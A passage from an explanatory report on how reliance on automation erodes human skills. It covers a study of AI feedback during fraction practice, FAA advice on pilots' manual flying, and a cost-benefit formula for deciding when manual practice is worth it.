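| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis combined the two groups that had feedback and compared them with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback roughly halved a person's odds of asking for the answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised their odds of solving a test problem (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant in the planned one-sided tests, but the improvement in solving test problems would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

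An odds ratio of 1.51 also sounds larger than the change in scores. Averaged over the two groups, people with feedback solved about 65.5% of the test problems and people without it about 60%, a difference of roughly a third of a problem out of six. Those with feedback had asked for the answer to about half a problem fewer out of nine. That little extra practice seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores, so the feedback may also have helped more directly, for example by prompting people to check whether they understood the method.

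The points made people use the assistant less, but didn't significantly reduce requests for answers or improve test scores. People may have avoided useful guidance along with the answers, even though asking for guidance carried no penalty. People with the points also reported more mental effort than those who got feedback.

Feedback seems to have worked mainly on people who had already started asking for answers. About 38% of the feedback group asked for at least one, compared with 39% of the group with AI alone. After asking for one answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, and people with feedback did so 56% of the time. This fits a small-scale version of the reliance loop, in which each request makes another more likely, and suggests that feedback weakened it. However, the people who kept asking were probably also those who found fractions hardest, which would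 produce a similar run of requests without any loop.

The feedback had little harm to prevent, because people who had AI without feedback scored only three points below those without AI, a gap that could easily be chance. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where the AI group did worse, the assistant disappeared without warning and most people used it mainly for answers. In this experiment, people knew that an unaided test was coming, and they had to ask specifically for an answer to get one. Those two features are easy to build and may do as much as the feedback to keep people practicing, but the experiment didn't vary them.

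Everyone took the test immediately after practising, so the results also don't show whether feedback would preserve a skill over months of daily use. Someone who gets the same kind of message after every task might well stop reading it.

### Rules and advice for pilots

Regulators have given pilots much advice on keeping their manual skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a safety notice that encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. The FAA updated the notice in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*.

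The FAA gives fuller guidance in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that airlines don't have to follow. The FAA recommends that airlines' policies identify suitable occasions for manual flying on ordinary flights, and that every pilot be fully aware of the aircraft's path and fully capable of flying it by hand. The agency also warns that a policy that covers only how to use the automation can shift responsibility for the flight from the pilots to the system.

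An extract that bLizZuE posted on a pilots' forum, in *AC 120-123 Flightpath Management*, encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and to practise with different combinations of systems switched off, including the flight director. Such practice was rare among the Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested. Flying by hand with the flight director off would exercise instrument scanning more than flying by hand with it on, but it would do less for navigation skills if the flight computer kept tracking the route.

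The FAA based its advice on studies of accidents and incidents in which pilots had managed the flight path badly. These studies show which problems matter, but not how much manual flying would prevent them. In recommendations on manual flying published by the FAA, an industry working group cited the study by Casner and colleagues as showing that cognitive skills "erode quickly" without practice. But the study used a single round of tests, so it can't show how quickly those skills erode.

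Binding rules on recent experience are much less demanding. In the United States and Europe, an airline pilot generally needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and can do them in a suitable simulator. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested had landed about three times as often as the rules require, and still flew much less accurately than the short-haul first officers. Meeting the minimum is therefore weak evidence that a pilot flies well by hand. Landings alone also give no practice at navigating without the flight computer or diagnosing a fault.

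An airline could test the FAA's advice by randomly assigning some crews to hand-fly one arrival a week and others one a month, then comparing them in a simulator after a year. Some of the simulator sessions should include navigation and fault-finding, since pilots could get better at landing without getting better at either of these.

Hospitals could make similar arrangements. The Japanese doctors who kept doing some colonoscopies without AI didn't get worse, but none of their colleagues used AI all the time, so the study can't show whether the colonoscopies without AI preserved their skills.

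### What manual practice costs

Practising without the automation takes time, and people may do the job worse while they practise. On the arrival, the 747 pilots made nearly three times as many speed errors when they flew by hand with the flight director as when they used the autopilot. Going by the pooled colonoscopy trials, if a hospital switched the AI off for 100 examinations to keep its doctors in practice, they might miss adenomas in eight patients that they would have found with the AI. Many of those adenomas would be tiny and harmless, but the patients would bear the risk so that the doctors could practise.

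People can avoid much of this harm by practising where mistakes hurt no one. Pilots can use simulators, and radiologists can read old scans with known diagnoses. Doctors could look for polyps in recorded colonoscopies, though that wouldn't let them practise moving the camera to see the whole lining.

Some skills may not be worth maintaining. *Designing Against Deskilling* points out that handing mental work to a tool is not harmful in itself and can free people to concentrate on something more important. Few people would want every flight planner to keep practicing with a circular slide rule if a second tablet could do the same job.

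Whether practice is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the automation fails, how much harm a failed takeover does and whether there is a backup. A simple calculation puts these together:

$$\text{yearly benefit of practice} = f \times b \times (q_0 - q_1) \times H$$

Here *f* is the number of failures a year, *b* is the chance that no backup handles a given failure, and *H* is the harm if the person then takes over badly. The chance of a bad takeover is *q*₀ without practice and *q*₁ with it.

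Suppose a plant's automation fails twice a year, a backup handles nine failures in ten, and operators have to take over for the rest. If a bad takeover costs €1 million and practice cuts the chance of a takeover going badly from 50% to 20%, practice saves an average of €60,000 a year (2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × €1 million). Practice that costs €20,000 a year would be worth it. If the automation failed only once in ten years, practice would save just €3,000 a year and would not be worth the cost. Without the backup, it would save €30,000 a year even at that lower failure rate, which would justify the cost.

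Even when automation is reliable, manual skills can still be worth practicing if a rare failure would kill people and nothing else would prevent the deaths. A backup system reduces the need for practice only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system. Casner and colleagues simulated a blockage that made every airspeed indicator wrong, so pilots couldn't find their true speed by checking another indicator.

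The calculation also leaves out skills that people use while the automation is working. Although a hospital can postpone routine scans for a day when its AI breaks down, its radiologists need to be able to read scans without help every day to find the cancers that the AI misses. The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for the figures their program calculated, so they needed to recognise a wrong write-off even if they didn't need to calculate every one by hand. Researchers don't yet know how much practice at doing a job people need to check it well. The inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions, which is a reason not to assume that very little is enough.

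An employer may also decide that only a few people need to keep a skill. That costs less than training everyone, but it is risky, as the Finnish firm found when its one expert on the rules left. If a company decides to stop maintaining a skill completely, it should change its emergency plans so that they don't depend on that skill.
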